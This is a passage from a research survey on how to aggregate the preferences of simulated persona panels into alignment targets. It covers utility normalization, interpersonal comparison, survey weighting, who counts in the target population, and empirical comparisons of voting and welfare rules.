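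If researchers try to avoid this problem by rescaling separately for each comparison, using only the two outcomes involved, the method becomes majority vote, which can produce cycles. Every persona gives 1 to its preferred outcome and 0 to the other, so the mean is the vote share. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that all statistical normalizations can produce cycles if they are recalculated for each decision. They prefer a single scale based on every choice a person might face, weighted by its probability, though they concede that this is much harder to apply. For a persona panel, the nearest equivalent is a long reference list that the researchers fix before they see any utilities.

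### Whether the scale is discovered or chosen

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins persuaded much of his profession that comparing people's utilities has no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," he wrote in a 1938 comment that Sen (1999) quotes in *The Possibility of Social Choice*. He thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical principle that science could not demonstrate, but he did not conclude that governments should ignore people's gains and losses. In the same comment, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with a fellow economist "very slender".

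Sen thinks economics lost a great deal when it stopped comparing different people's utilities. Economists were left with each person's separate ranking, which contains much the same information as a vote. They came to judge a change usually by whether it makes everyone better off. That test can't be used to judge a change that helps some people and hurts others, as nearly every tax does.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends the comparisons as fallible but meaningful. Somebody with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will ask which friend would enjoy it most, and usually has some idea of the answer. He supposes that psychological laws determine everyone's utility from their circumstances and personal characteristics:

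utility of person i = V(circumstances, characteristics of i)

The function V is the same for everyone, and people differ only in their inputs to it. Nobody knows V exactly, so mistakes in comparing utilities are likely, especially for people from unfamiliar cultures. Harsanyi concedes that some comparisons may be impossible, such as how much pleasure others get from abstract art that the observer doesn't enjoy.

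A language model that plays every persona resembles an estimate of V, since it takes a situation and a profile and returns an answer. Researchers could ask it directly whether the nurse in Ohio would lose more from a carbon tax than the electrician in Texas would gain. But the answer would depend on how the model weighs different people's interests, and the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues found in GPT-4o are a reason not to trust it with that comparison.

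Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, instead looks for a natural unit in the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. Fitted utilities have a similar unit, because they measure the gap between two outcomes by how reliably a persona tells them apart. But Ng's unit is a feeling, while a persona's reliability may reflect only the wording of the question.

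Researchers can normalize people's utilities without discovering how they actually compare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three claims a researcher could be making by normalizing. People's ranges or variances might really be equal. They might differ, but fairness might require treating them as equal so that someone with very strong desires cannot dominate. Or there may be no fact about how they compare, in which case a common scale is just a way to reach an equitable agreement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave the choice open and disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories actually compare. Börgers and Choo present their conditions as a description of how a planner might choose, not as an argument for choosing that way.

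For persona panels, the first claim has almost no support, since nothing in a census profile suggests that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart. Sen pointed out in 1970 that range normalization is not the only symmetrical option, because one could instead set each person's worst outcome to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. Range and variance normalization are therefore best seen as rules about influence, much like one person, one vote. Researchers who use them should defend them as fair and not describe the result as a measure of who cares most.

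A rough comparison is sometimes enough. Sen has worked on partial comparability, which sets limits on the exchange rates between people's utilities instead of fixing them exactly. If Groups 1 and 2 in the original panel share a scale, B has the highest mean as long as the utility gap between Group 3's best and worst options is at least 64% of theirs. Someone unsure whether Group 3 cares as much as the other groups or ten times as much can still choose B with confidence.

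### Rules that avoid the comparison

Majority vote and the Borda order don't depend on units, but they discard all information about the strength of preferences, including how strongly a persona holds one preference compared with another. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey recommend the median for judging price changes partly because it doesn't require comparing how strongly people feel. But the median person gains from a change whenever more than half of people do, so between two outcomes the median picks the same one as majority vote. In the panel, replacing B with A gives a median gain of 0.5, even though fifteen personas lose 10.

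The Nash product keeps more information because it uses the ratios between one persona's gains, so it can reflect that Group 3 values B ten times as much as C. With a fixed baseline, adding D doesn't change the order of the other outcomes. The rule still can't reflect that one persona cares more than another. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, discuss a version that measures gains from each person's own minimum. This removes the dependence on the zero point as well as the unit, but the baseline then moves whenever a new outcome becomes somebody's worst.

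In a large panel, differences in scale may partly cancel out. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that very noisy comparisons can often identify the option with the highest total utility, or one close to it, if the population is large and statistically regular. Even the Borda rule can do so. If half the members of every group doubled their utility numbers, each group's contribution would rise by half and the order of the options' mean utilities would not change. Differences in scale can distort the result when they go along with differences in opinion, as when only the supporters of B use large numbers.

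### How people and personas use scales

People do use rating scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people who had rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100 in a public dataset called PRISM. Some squeezed their ratings into part of the scale, some stretched them, and some started from a higher baseline. Raj first trained a reward model on everybody's preferences, then described each person's ratings by a straight line:

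rating = slope × model score + baseline + noise

A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each person's slope and baseline toward the average, and moves them further when the person has given fewer ratings. On ratings that Raj held back, the typical error fell 8.58%, from 25.5 points with one line for everybody to 23.3 points. On PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful AI responses are, it fell 9.66%. The correction began to help once a person had given about five ratings, but it made predictions worse for 28.1% of people.

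On PRISM, correcting the baselines alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and correcting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. This is good evidence that baselines differ, but weaker evidence about units. When every persona rates every outcome, different baselines cancel out, so only the units matter for the mean. Different baselines would distort the averages in a design like the citizen-assembly experiment, where different personas answer different questions.

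A low slope may also mean either that a person uses only a narrow part of the rating scale or that their tastes differ from those of the average rater, on whom the reward model is based. Raj reports that slopes vary mostly because people's values differ, not because their ratings are noisy. Dividing by the slope would therefore not put everyone's strength of preference on one scale.

Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English predicted these differences. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in baselines. A census profile therefore gives a language model little basis for imitating how a particular person would use a scale. If personas with different profiles do use scales differently, the model or the prompt is the more likely cause.

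Studies of digital twins have found that simulated ratings vary less than real ones, but nobody appears to have published separate estimates of scale use for census personas. If every persona compressed its ratings equally, the order of the mean ratings would not change. Equal compression is doubtful, however, because the citizen-assembly prompts steered only the Republican personas away from the centre. If asked for ratings, those personas might give more extreme numbers and so count for more in a raw mean. Researchers could check this by comparing the spread of ratings between the two parties, with and without those instructions.

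## Who is counted, and with what weight

Normalization determines how much influence each persona's utilities have. The number of personas of each kind also matters, and a small change in those numbers can move an option from first place to last. Suppose researchers find that the three groups in the panel of one hundred should have 49, 35 and 16 members instead of 52, 33 and 15. B then beats A by 51 votes to 49, C beats A by the same margin, and B beats C by 65 to 35. The majority order changes from A, B, C to B, C, A.

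The results of other rules change less. B still has the highest mean utility, although C, at 0.51, moves just ahead of A, at 0.49. The Borda order, which a pooled fit follows, remains B, A, C. Majority vote is more sensitive because it depends only on whether each vote share is above or below 50%, and both of A's shares were 52%.

### From a population to a panel

The target population is everyone whose preferences a panel is supposed to represent. The sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw the panel's members. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) describes South Korea's yearly survey of media use, which uses a list of census districts as its frame. The surveyors drew 600 districts, giving those with more households a higher chance of selection, and enrolled about ten households in each. Even with a careful frame, a panel can still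 become unrepresentative as people drop out. By 2019, 3,556 of the original 5,109 households remained, and the surveyors added 1,027 new ones that year.

Researchers can correct a panel's mix in advance with quotas, which fix how many members it has from each group, such as 51 women in every 100. They can also correct it afterwards with weights, counting each member of an underrepresented group as more than one person and each member of an overrepresented group as less than one.

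Raking is a common way to set weights for several traits at once. It matches the panel to the population on one trait, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. For example, it can correct a panel that is 60% young and 60% urban when the population is 50% young and 50% urban.

| Members | Panel | After matching age | After matching region | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, urban | 40 | 33.3 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
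| Young, rural | 20 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 20.7 |
| Old, urban | 20 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Old, rural | 20 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

Raking needs only the population's totals for each trait, but it preserves the panel's original link between traits. In the example, the odds of living in a city are twice as high for young members as for old ones, both before and after raking. If age and region are unrelated in the population, each row should be 25, and raking does not produce that result. Cell poststratification avoids this problem by weighting every combination of traits to its true share, but it requires a population count for every combination and fails when a combination has no panel members.

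Unequal weights make a panel less precise, because a few heavily weighted members can sway the result. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted members would give the same precision:

n_eff = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the members' weights. The raked panel of 100 has an effective size of 93. Weights vary much more in the Korean media survey, so its 8,693 respondents have an effective size of about 2,961.

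Researchers can create more personas of whatever kind is missing. Kim and Cho paid about $25 for a panel of 8,000 on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. But extra personas may add little information. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) gave each persona four traits, so a panel of 500 contained only 57 to 120 different prompts, and personas with the same prompt answered almost identically. Accounting for this made the confidence intervals about 2.3 times as wide. The formula above uses only the weights, so it does not detect such duplication.

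A panel that matches its population can also go out of date. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a public set of a million Korean personas with official statistics on sex, age and province. Subgroup shares were off by at most 0.75 percentage points against the population register for January 2025, but by up to 1.81 points against the register for April 2026. People aged 70 and over were underrepresented by 1.13 points in the later comparison. The personas had stayed the same while the country aged, and a retrained model would go out of date in the same way.

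To match the later register exactly, Song and Hong needed weights between 0.87 and 1.24, well within the 0.7 to 1.5 that South Korea's election-polling standards allow. The change that moved A from first place to last needs only weights between 0.94 and 1.07. Ordinary weights can therefore reverse a close majority if the traits used for weighting correlate with opinions.

### Whose preferences belong in the target

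Statistical methods can't determine who belongs in the target population, including whether to count residents or voters. Residents live under a country's laws whether or not they can vote, which is a reason to include children and foreigners. A reason to count voters instead is that they already have the authority to decide public questions, and a target based on their preferences can have some of that authority.

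According to Song and Hong, South Korea had 1.93 million foreign residents aged 19 and over in 2024, or 4.3% of adult residents. If Korean nationals prefer A to B by 52% to 48%, including foreign residents reverses the result only if more than 94% of them prefer B. That level of agreement is unlikely on a carbon tax but quite possible on the rules for renewing a work visa. This suggests that the definition of the population matters most on questions about the people it leaves out, who also have the most at stake.

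A second choice is whether to draw the panel from one country or the whole world. A national panel suits a model that a government runs for its own citizens, but a company's model may have users everywhere. If everyone in the world had an equal chance of selection, a panel of 100 would contain about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese people and 4 Americans, and at least 93 of the United Nations' 193 members would have nobody on it.

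Equal weight per country would give small countries a voice, but a resident of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would count roughly 140,000 times as much as a resident of India. Defenders can argue that countries are separate societies with their own laws and traditions, and that a few large populations would otherwise outvote the rest on everything. In 1946 the psychiatrist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise for a world assembly, in which a country's weight is the square root of its population. India would then have about 370 times Tuvalu's weight. He reasoned that one person's chance of deciding a national vote falls with the square root of the population, so these weights would equalize people's influence. This assumes that each country casts all its votes as a bloc. Personas vote individually, so equal weight per persona already gives them equal influence, and favouring small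 countries would need a different justification.

Some people affected by a target cannot be on any list. A carbon tax, for instance, affects people who are not yet born. Researchers could add personas to represent them, but even a few could change the result. If five such personas joined the original panel of one hundred and ranked A last, B would beat A by 53 votes to 52. It is also unclear how many personas to add. Future people may vastly outnumber the living, so giving each person one vote could give them nearly all the power, and no survey can check what they want.

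Asking every persona to consider effects on absent people avoids having to decide how to count those people, but it relies on the personas' goodwill. People who are alive but excluded can instead be added to the panel. Under mean utility, members with more at stake have larger utilities and already count for more, so giving them extra weight would count their stake twice. Majority vote ignores stakes, so under that rule only the choice of members and weights can reflect who has more at stake.

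### The weights in the citizen-assembly experiment

The citizen-assembly experiment sampled its simulated citizens from individual records in the American Community Survey. The survey covers all U.S. residents, including children and noncitizens, and the published method describes no filter for age or citizenship, nor does it mention using the weights that show how many residents each record represents. Without those weights, some groups would be overrepresented.

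Drawing whole records has the advantage of keeping each person's traits together. Census tables usually give the totals for each trait separately, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that combining traits from such tables can produce a persona that earns $500,000 a year but cannot afford health insurance.

Party is the exception, because the researchers in effect assigned it by coin toss. A persona from Wyoming was therefore as likely to be a Democrat as one from Vermont, and party was unrelated to income, ethnicity or occupation. An even split is easy to defend as fair to both parties, but it is a choice to give them equal influence, whatever their shares of the public.

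The method also left out independents. America in One Room, a deliberation held in 2019, brought together 526 registered voters recruited by probability sampling. Wali and Tayyab's *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) counts 200 independents, 194 Democrats and 132 Republicans among them. Many independents lean toward one party, so leaving them out may distort the results less than these numbers suggest. Still, a panel without them is likely to look more partisan than the country.

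Assigning parties at random does not guarantee balance on a given question. With six personas, one party would have at least five of the votes on 22% of questions, or about 2,800 of the 12,746. Reserving three seats for each party would have prevented this without adding personas.

A panel of six would give noisy results even with a perfect sampling frame. If 60% of the population prefers one outcome, six randomly drawn personas will tie 28% of the time, and most will favor the less popular outcome 18% of the time. On questions that close, even a model that always chose the population's preferred outcome would agree with the panel's majority on only 75% of untied questions. The retrained model agreed with the majority on 90.6% of test questions, so most of those questions probably divided the personas much more unevenly than 60 to 40.

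This noise affects training on vote shares less than testing on majorities, because errors on different questions about the same outcome tend to cancel. To bring the chance of a wrong majority below 5% on a question that splits 60–40, the researchers would have needed roughly 70 personas per question, or about 890,000 answers instead of 76,476.

### A representative panel of real raters

Researchers who work with real people cannot create the members a panel lacks. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to build a representative panel from the 1,394 raters in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings that Raj also used. They used sortition, which selects members by lottery, as citizens' assemblies do. Their quotas matched American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that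 could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

Many different sets of 145 raters meet the quotas, so an algorithm set the probability of drawing each one. It made the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This keeps people with rare combinations of traits from having almost no chance, and it gives raters with the same traits the same chance.

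Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two training schemes. For the "Hard Panel", they drew one panel and trained a model only on its members' comparisons. For the "Soft Panel", they kept all the raters and weighted each by the chance of selection, π. Both schemes average each rater's comparisons first, so that people who rated more responses do not get more influence. If Lᵢ is the average loss on rater i's comparisons and the panel has k members, then

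expected Hard Panel loss = (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ) / k = Soft Panel loss

Rater i is on the panel in a fraction πᵢ of draws, and these fractions add up to k across all raters, so over many draws the two schemes train toward the same target.

The models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each answered 3,000 questions about the 75 clauses of the constitution that Huang and colleagues had drawn up with the American public, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they fitted the clauses. The Hard Panel model won 61.8% of the time against an unweighted model trained on all the raters' comparisons, and 57.6% of the time against a model trained on comparisons from 230 raters marked in PRISM as representative of the United States. The Soft Panel model beat the unweighted model only 52.0% of the time. The order was the same with two smaller versions of Llama.

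The Hard Panel did much better than the Soft Panel even though both have the same expected objective, so better representation cannot easily explain the difference. The 145 people drawn may have suited the constitution unusually well. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, and the confidence interval for their main result, 60.2% to 63.4%, reflects variation among the questions but not among possible panels.

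Repetition may also have affected the ranking. All the models had the same number of training steps, so the Hard Panel model trained on its 5,737 comparisons about twenty times, while the model using the full set of 57,750 trained on them twice. The two models with small datasets ranked above the two with large ones. Shorter training for the small datasets left the order unchanged, but the Hard Panel model still made about twelve passes through its data. The comparison does not include a model trained on 145 raters picked without quotas, which would help separate the effect of representation from that of a small dataset.

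The Soft Panel is a cleaner test because it uses the same comparisons as the unweighted model. Its advantage was slight, and may come partly from giving prolific raters less influence. The sampling frame is also weak because only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The panel resembles American adults on seven traits, but most of its members may have no first-hand knowledge of American life.

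The citizen-assembly experiment depends less on a single draw of personas, because it used six new ones for each question and chance differences between them average out over thousands of questions. A more serious problem is that the personas may not answer as the people they represent would.

### What weights cannot correct

A weight changes how much a persona's answer counts, not the answer. Suppose W is a group's true share of the population, s is the real support for an outcome within that group, and ŝ is the support among its personas. If the panel's weights are perfect, its error is

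W₁(ŝ₁ − s₁) + W₂(ŝ₂ − s₂) + … + Wₘ(ŝₘ − sₘ)

for a population with m groups. Perfect weights thus leave the average of the groups' own errors. These may cancel out, but weighting does nothing to make them cancel.

Simulated answers can be far off even within a demographic group. Before simulating their assembly on nuclear power, Jang and colleagues asked 640 Korean personas eight policy questions and compared the answers with national surveys. The average gap within demographic groups was 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51, so their profiles predicted these differences no better than chance.

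On some questions, the errors were large enough to reverse the majority. When asked how the government should support marriage and childbirth, 56% of people preferred tax benefits to cash, but only 11% of personas did. Jang and colleagues reweighted the personas in each group to match the real mix of sex, age, education and region, but this only reduced the average gap on the four environmental questions from 25.0 to 24.2 points. A separate panel of 256 American personas did no better, and 97% of them took a position on abortion that 61% of Americans hold.

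Doudkin found even less benefit from weighting. Across six surveys from the United States, Britain and Germany, raking slightly increased the average error, from 17.56 to 17.71 points. One reason is that weighting can't recover answers that no persona gave. In a survey where 22.1% of Americans said they had visited an emergency room, two of the five models produced no persona that had.

Changing the question helped much more than changing the weights. When Doudkin asked each persona how likely it was to choose each option, instead of asking it to choose, the average error fell to 10.64 points. On the three surveys that best matched the simulated populations, personas that chose options were off by an average of 12.39 points, and a model asked directly for national percentages, without personas, was off by 6.27. Personas that gave probabilities did slightly better than the direct question,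 with an average error of 5.34 points after a correction for one survey's limit on the number of answers.

Richer profiles do not reliably help either. Li and colleagues simulated American presidential elections using personas with different amounts of text written by language models. Personas with only census traits came closest to the real results. As the models added more detail, the simulated voters moved to the left, until every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. In the Korean study, the average gap was no smaller with a full life story than with a short list of demographic traits. The bare profiles in the citizen-assembly experiment may therefore have been a sensible choice.

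The views of a panel meant to stand in for a citizens' assembly should also change as those of real participants do. Wali and Tayyab gave personas the traits of the 526 people in America in One Room and asked them 72 questions before and after they read balanced policy briefings. Five of the questions measured hostility toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 10. The real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on average, while personas run on GPT-5.1 became more hostile by 0.50 points.

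| Party | Change in people | Change in GPT-5.1 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.07 | +0.37 |
| Republicans | −0.37 | +0.41 |
| Independents | −0.26 | +0.69 |

No set of party weights can correct this, because any weighted average of the three positive numbers is positive. Three of the other four models moved in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek V3 hardly moved. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the real participants also discussed the issues with one another, while the personas in the main test only read. None of the five models is current. But GPT-5.1's personas also became 0.75 points less hostile after reading articles about pasta, gardening and chess, so changes in their answers are poor evidence that they were weighing arguments.

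Real survey answers can correct some of these errors. Kim and Cho had Gemini and the Korean model EXAONE each simulate about 8,000 personas and asked which digital services they used. Even after weighting by sex and age, the overall results were off by 14 to 19 points. Gemini's errors followed a stereotype about age, while EXAONE's fitted a general tendency to agree. Kim and Cho then used 30% of the real survey to estimate each model's errors and subtract them. This reduced the average error within sex and age groups from 18.3 to 4.9 points for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE.

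Yet using the same real answers directly, without personas, gave an error of 3.6 points. The corrected personas did better only when fewer than roughly 250 to 860 real answers were available, and then by at most 2.3 points. These questions were about habits, such as watching streamed video, and preferences between states of the world may be harder to predict. Interviews cannot cover thousands of pairs of outcomes, but asking a few hundred people about a few dozen pairs would show which groups' personas are wrong before anyone decides how much weight to give those groups.

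## How much the choice of rule changes the result

The aggregation rule looks decisive in the panel of one hundred because the panel's groups have the preferences on which the rules differ, and real groups may not. Researchers can measure the difference between two rules by counting the pairs of outcomes they rank in opposite orders, or by calculating how much utility people lose under one of them. In the panel, majority vote and mean utility rank only one of the three pairs, A and B, in opposite orders. Choosing A instead of B lowers mean utility by 73% with the raw utilities, but by less than 10% if each persona's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

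### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules on people's real choices in four areas. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, which of two recipients should get donated food, which of two chatbot responses was better, and which of two groups a runaway car should spare.

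The method describes each option by a list of features. For a kidney patient, these include the years of life a transplant would add and the years already spent waiting. The researchers use each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives each feature, and the weighted sum of an option's features is the person's utility for that option. For each feature, they then calculate what a model's choices deliver on average compared with a coin toss. They call the resulting list of numbers the model's impact.

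Suppose one patient would gain ten years of life and has waited two, while the other would gain five and has waited four. Compared with a coin toss, always choosing the first patient means that the recipient gains 2.5 more years of life on average and has waited one year less. A citizen who values a year of life at 1 and a year of waiting at 2 gains 0.5 from this policy, while one who values them at 1 and 3 loses 0.5. Because every citizen's gain or loss can be calculated from the same two differences, the researchers could compare rules without retraining a language model.

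The benchmark is the rule that maximises mean utility. The table compares it with a random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly drawn participant would. The loss is the fraction of the best possible gain over a coin toss that the random dictatorship fails to achieve.

| Choices about | Accuracy of fitted utilities on new choices | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
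| Kidneys | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

These losses would be substantial even if majority vote and mean utility agreed on every question. A margin of 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%. If the 83% prefer the option with the higher mean, both rules choose it, but a randomly selected participant chooses it only 83% of the time and so gives up 34% of the gain. The actual loss on kidneys was less than half of that, which implies that participants agreed more on the questions with the most at stake. The table therefore shows the loss from answering in proportion to opinion. It is a poor guide to how often majority vote and mean utility conflict. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not include majority vote in the comparison.

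The figures are relevant to pooled fits because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model that chooses answers with a pooled fit's probabilities gives each person the same average welfare as they would get from a model that follows a random annotator on each question, if the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. A model that always takes the option with the higher fitted utility avoids the welfare loss from choosing at random, but it may consistently choose the wrong option.

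The trolley result is the least reliable because the fitted utilities predicted new trolley choices worse than guessing 50% every time, with an average cross-entropy loss of 1.005 compared with 0.693. Some of the apparent disagreement between participants must therefore be estimation error, which would shrink the margins and inflate the loss.

On food donations, participants mostly agreed about which features count in a recipient's favour, yet the loss was larger than on chatbot responses, where they often disagreed. People who favour both closer and poorer recipients can still vote differently when one recipient is closer and another is poorer.

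An average also doesn't show harm to individuals. Some of the 2,387 people who rated chatbot responses did worse under the mean, the pooled fit and the random dictatorship alike than they would have with a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues were able to prevent this by maximising the mean while guaranteeing everybody a minimum. The mean fell as they raised the minimum, mostly because of a few people who would otherwise have been below it.

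### Survey answers about electric vehicles

Shirali and colleagues found a survey question on which the Borda order and mean utility have different winners. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with neither leaning (7%), and treated each group as one type of person. They estimated a group's utility for an answer as the logarithm of the share of the group that gave it.

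When all answers appear equally often in the comparisons, "not too likely" has the highest Borda score, although it is each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with neither leaning, has the highest mean. With a different mix of answers in the comparisons, another answer has the highest Borda score. Shirali and colleagues call this change in the mix slight, but it moves a fifth of the total probability, the same share that each answer has when five are equally common.

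The paper uses this question as an illustration and reports that the two orders agree on most of the others. Across 1,519 Pew questions, changing the mix of answers could alter the Borda order in 306 cases and the top answer in 136, or 9%. No mix would change the order in the other 80%, probably in part because the party groups often gave similar answers. But the method treats all disagreement within a party as noise, so a panel of individual personas could produce more conflicts between rules.

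### Two rankings of the same patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared Borda scores with Kemeny's rule on complete rankings. The researchers described eight kidney patients, each of whom was young or old, drank rarely or often, and was otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Nine language models chose between every pair of patients in 30 separate runs, and the researchers treated each run as a voter.

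For every model, both rules gave first place to the young, healthy patient who rarely drank. The two rules produced identical full rankings for six of the nine models. They ordered one of the 28 pairs differently for each of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two pairs differently for Gemma 3 27B.

Reversing even one pair can change what a ranking implies. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the old, healthy patient who rarely drank in 58% of that patient's comparisons, and the young, frequent drinker with a history of cancer in 42%, so the Borda order places the old patient higher. Kemeny's rule places the young patient higher because at least half the runs preferred that patient when the two were compared directly. As a result, every young patient outranks every old one under Kemeny's rule, while drinking habits can outweigh age in the Borda order.

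This study aggregates one model's repeated choices rather than the choices of different citizens. In a related test with 14 pairs of patients, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, while the figure for each model was between 0.2% and 6.2%. A panel that disagreed as much as the human participants did would probably produce more reversals.

A rule can also correct part of a ranking without choosing a better winner for the minority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulated the example in which a pooled linear fit reverses a unanimous preference, with 60% of voters in the larger camp, and compared that fit with the Copeland-based rule that Ge and colleagues proposed as a remedy. Under both rules, the winner had a utility of −2 for the smaller camp, the lowest of any outcome. Respecting the unanimous preference did not help that camp get a better winner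 because the preference concerned two outcomes at the bottom of the majority's order.

### Consensus statements under three welfare functions

An early experiment by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, found no advantage in matching the rule to the goal. Groups of four or five people in Britain wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 group statements, and a second model predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft. A welfare function then selected one:

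W = ( (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n )^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the participants' predicted utilities, and α sets how much priority the least satisfied get. When α is 0, W is the mean. As α approaches 1, W approaches the nth root of the Nash product, and as α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest utility. For two people with utilities of 1 and 4, W in these three cases is 2.5, 2 and 1.

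Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the mean, the Nash product and the minimum, then asked participants to rate them. They expected each method to do best by its own measure, but none did. The only reliable difference contradicted this expectation. Statements selected for the highest mean did better by the minimum than statements selected for the highest minimum.

The researchers suggest that maximising the mean already helped the least satisfied participants. Prediction errors may also have contributed, because the minimum depends on a single uncertain prediction, while errors partly cancel in a mean. The model also wrote every draft as a possible consensus, so there would have been few drafts that some members loved and others hated.

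Using any welfare function made more difference than the choice of function. On questions that divided the group, everyone at least mildly agreed with statements selected by the mean in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% for statements from the same model without the selection step.

If nobody specifies a rule, the result can depend on which language model combines the preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave three models 600 sets of group preferences on which two rules conflict. The models always made a choice, but they differed in how often they followed each rule, even when users explicitly left the decision to them.

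### When the rules agree

A short calculation shows when majority vote and mean utility conflict. Suppose a fraction m of the panel prefers one outcome and everyone else prefers another. The mean favours the minority's outcome only if its members care, on average, more than

(1 − m) / m

times as much as the majority. This ratio is 1.08 for a minority of 48%, 1.5 for 40%, 4 for 20% and 99 for 1%. At the average split in the kidney data, the minority would have to care about five times as much as the majority. Near-consensus therefore protects against a conflict unless a few people have extreme preferences.

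In the panel of one hundred, 52 personas prefer A to B, but the 48 who prefer B care 6.9 times as much on the raw scale and 1.3 times as much after range normalization. Both figures exceed 1.08 (52/48), so B has the higher total utility either way, even though the majority prefers A. Aouad and colleagues proved for the Sign Estimator that no such conflict occurs when disagreement is symmetrical around the mean. Conflicts arise when disagreement is skewed, with many mild preferences on one side and a few strong ones on the other.

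Close votes make conflicts more likely but not necessarily more harmful. If both sides care roughly equally, the two outcomes have nearly the same mean utility, so choosing the wrong one loses little utility. For example, A beats C by 52 votes to 48, and its mean is only 0.04 higher. A count of reversed pairs can therefore exaggerate how much the choice of rule matters, unless researchers also report the differences in mean utility.

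Pooled fits and majority vote conflict for a different reason, since neither measures strength of preference directly. They can produce different orders only when the pooled Bradley–Terry utility fails to reproduce some vote shares, which researchers can check by comparing its predictions with the votes. In the panel, the predictions are off by six percentage points, enough to reverse a vote of 52 to 48 but not one of 67 to 33.

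### Whether the difference survives training

Shirali and colleagues tested whether training on two different targets produces different models. They used DPO to retrain Llama-3-8B on the three simulated types from their test of reward models. A randomly drawn type labelled each pair for the pooled target, while the mean-based target used unanimous answers as labels.

The model with the pooled target ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the mean, compared with 71.7% for the other model. This gap of 4.3 percentage points is the same as in the test with reward models, where both scores were about 22 points higher. The advantage ranged from 1.0 to 8.7 points across five runs. It may partly reflect cleaner data, because labels on which all three types agree contain less random noise. Even the better model ranked 28% of pairs incorrectly, so imperfect training mattered far more than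 the choice of target.

Other kinds of training, such as maximising a fitted reward, can enlarge small differences, and Halpern and colleagues warn that this can magnify minor aggregation errors too. In the panel of one hundred, the pooled fit puts B ahead of A by 0.15. If the original model favours neither and the penalty is at the top of its usual range, the trained model produces B about 4.5 times as often as A.

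*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) comes closer to a full comparison of rules. It fine-tuned models on human ratings combined in five ways and compared how much each method reduced toxicity. This is a useful practical measure, but a less toxic model has not necessarily learned the preferences its rule selected. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function to decide whose feedback to collect before training with DPO, not to combine people's preferences into different targets.

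### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have built several targets from one persona panel and retrained the same model on each. A suitable test could start with 100 fixed personas and 50 outcomes. If every persona compared all 1,225 pairs of outcomes ten times, five in each order, the panel would produce about 1.2 million answers. Researchers could then rank the outcomes by Kemeny's rule, a pooled fit, and mean utility with and without normalization.

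Before any training, they could report the share of pairs that each two targets reverse. Kendall's rank correlation expresses the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is

τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs reversed)

The correlation between majority vote and mean utility is 0.33 in the panel of one hundred. In the kidney study, the correlation is 0.93 for the two models with one reversed pair and 0.86 for the model with two reversed pairs.

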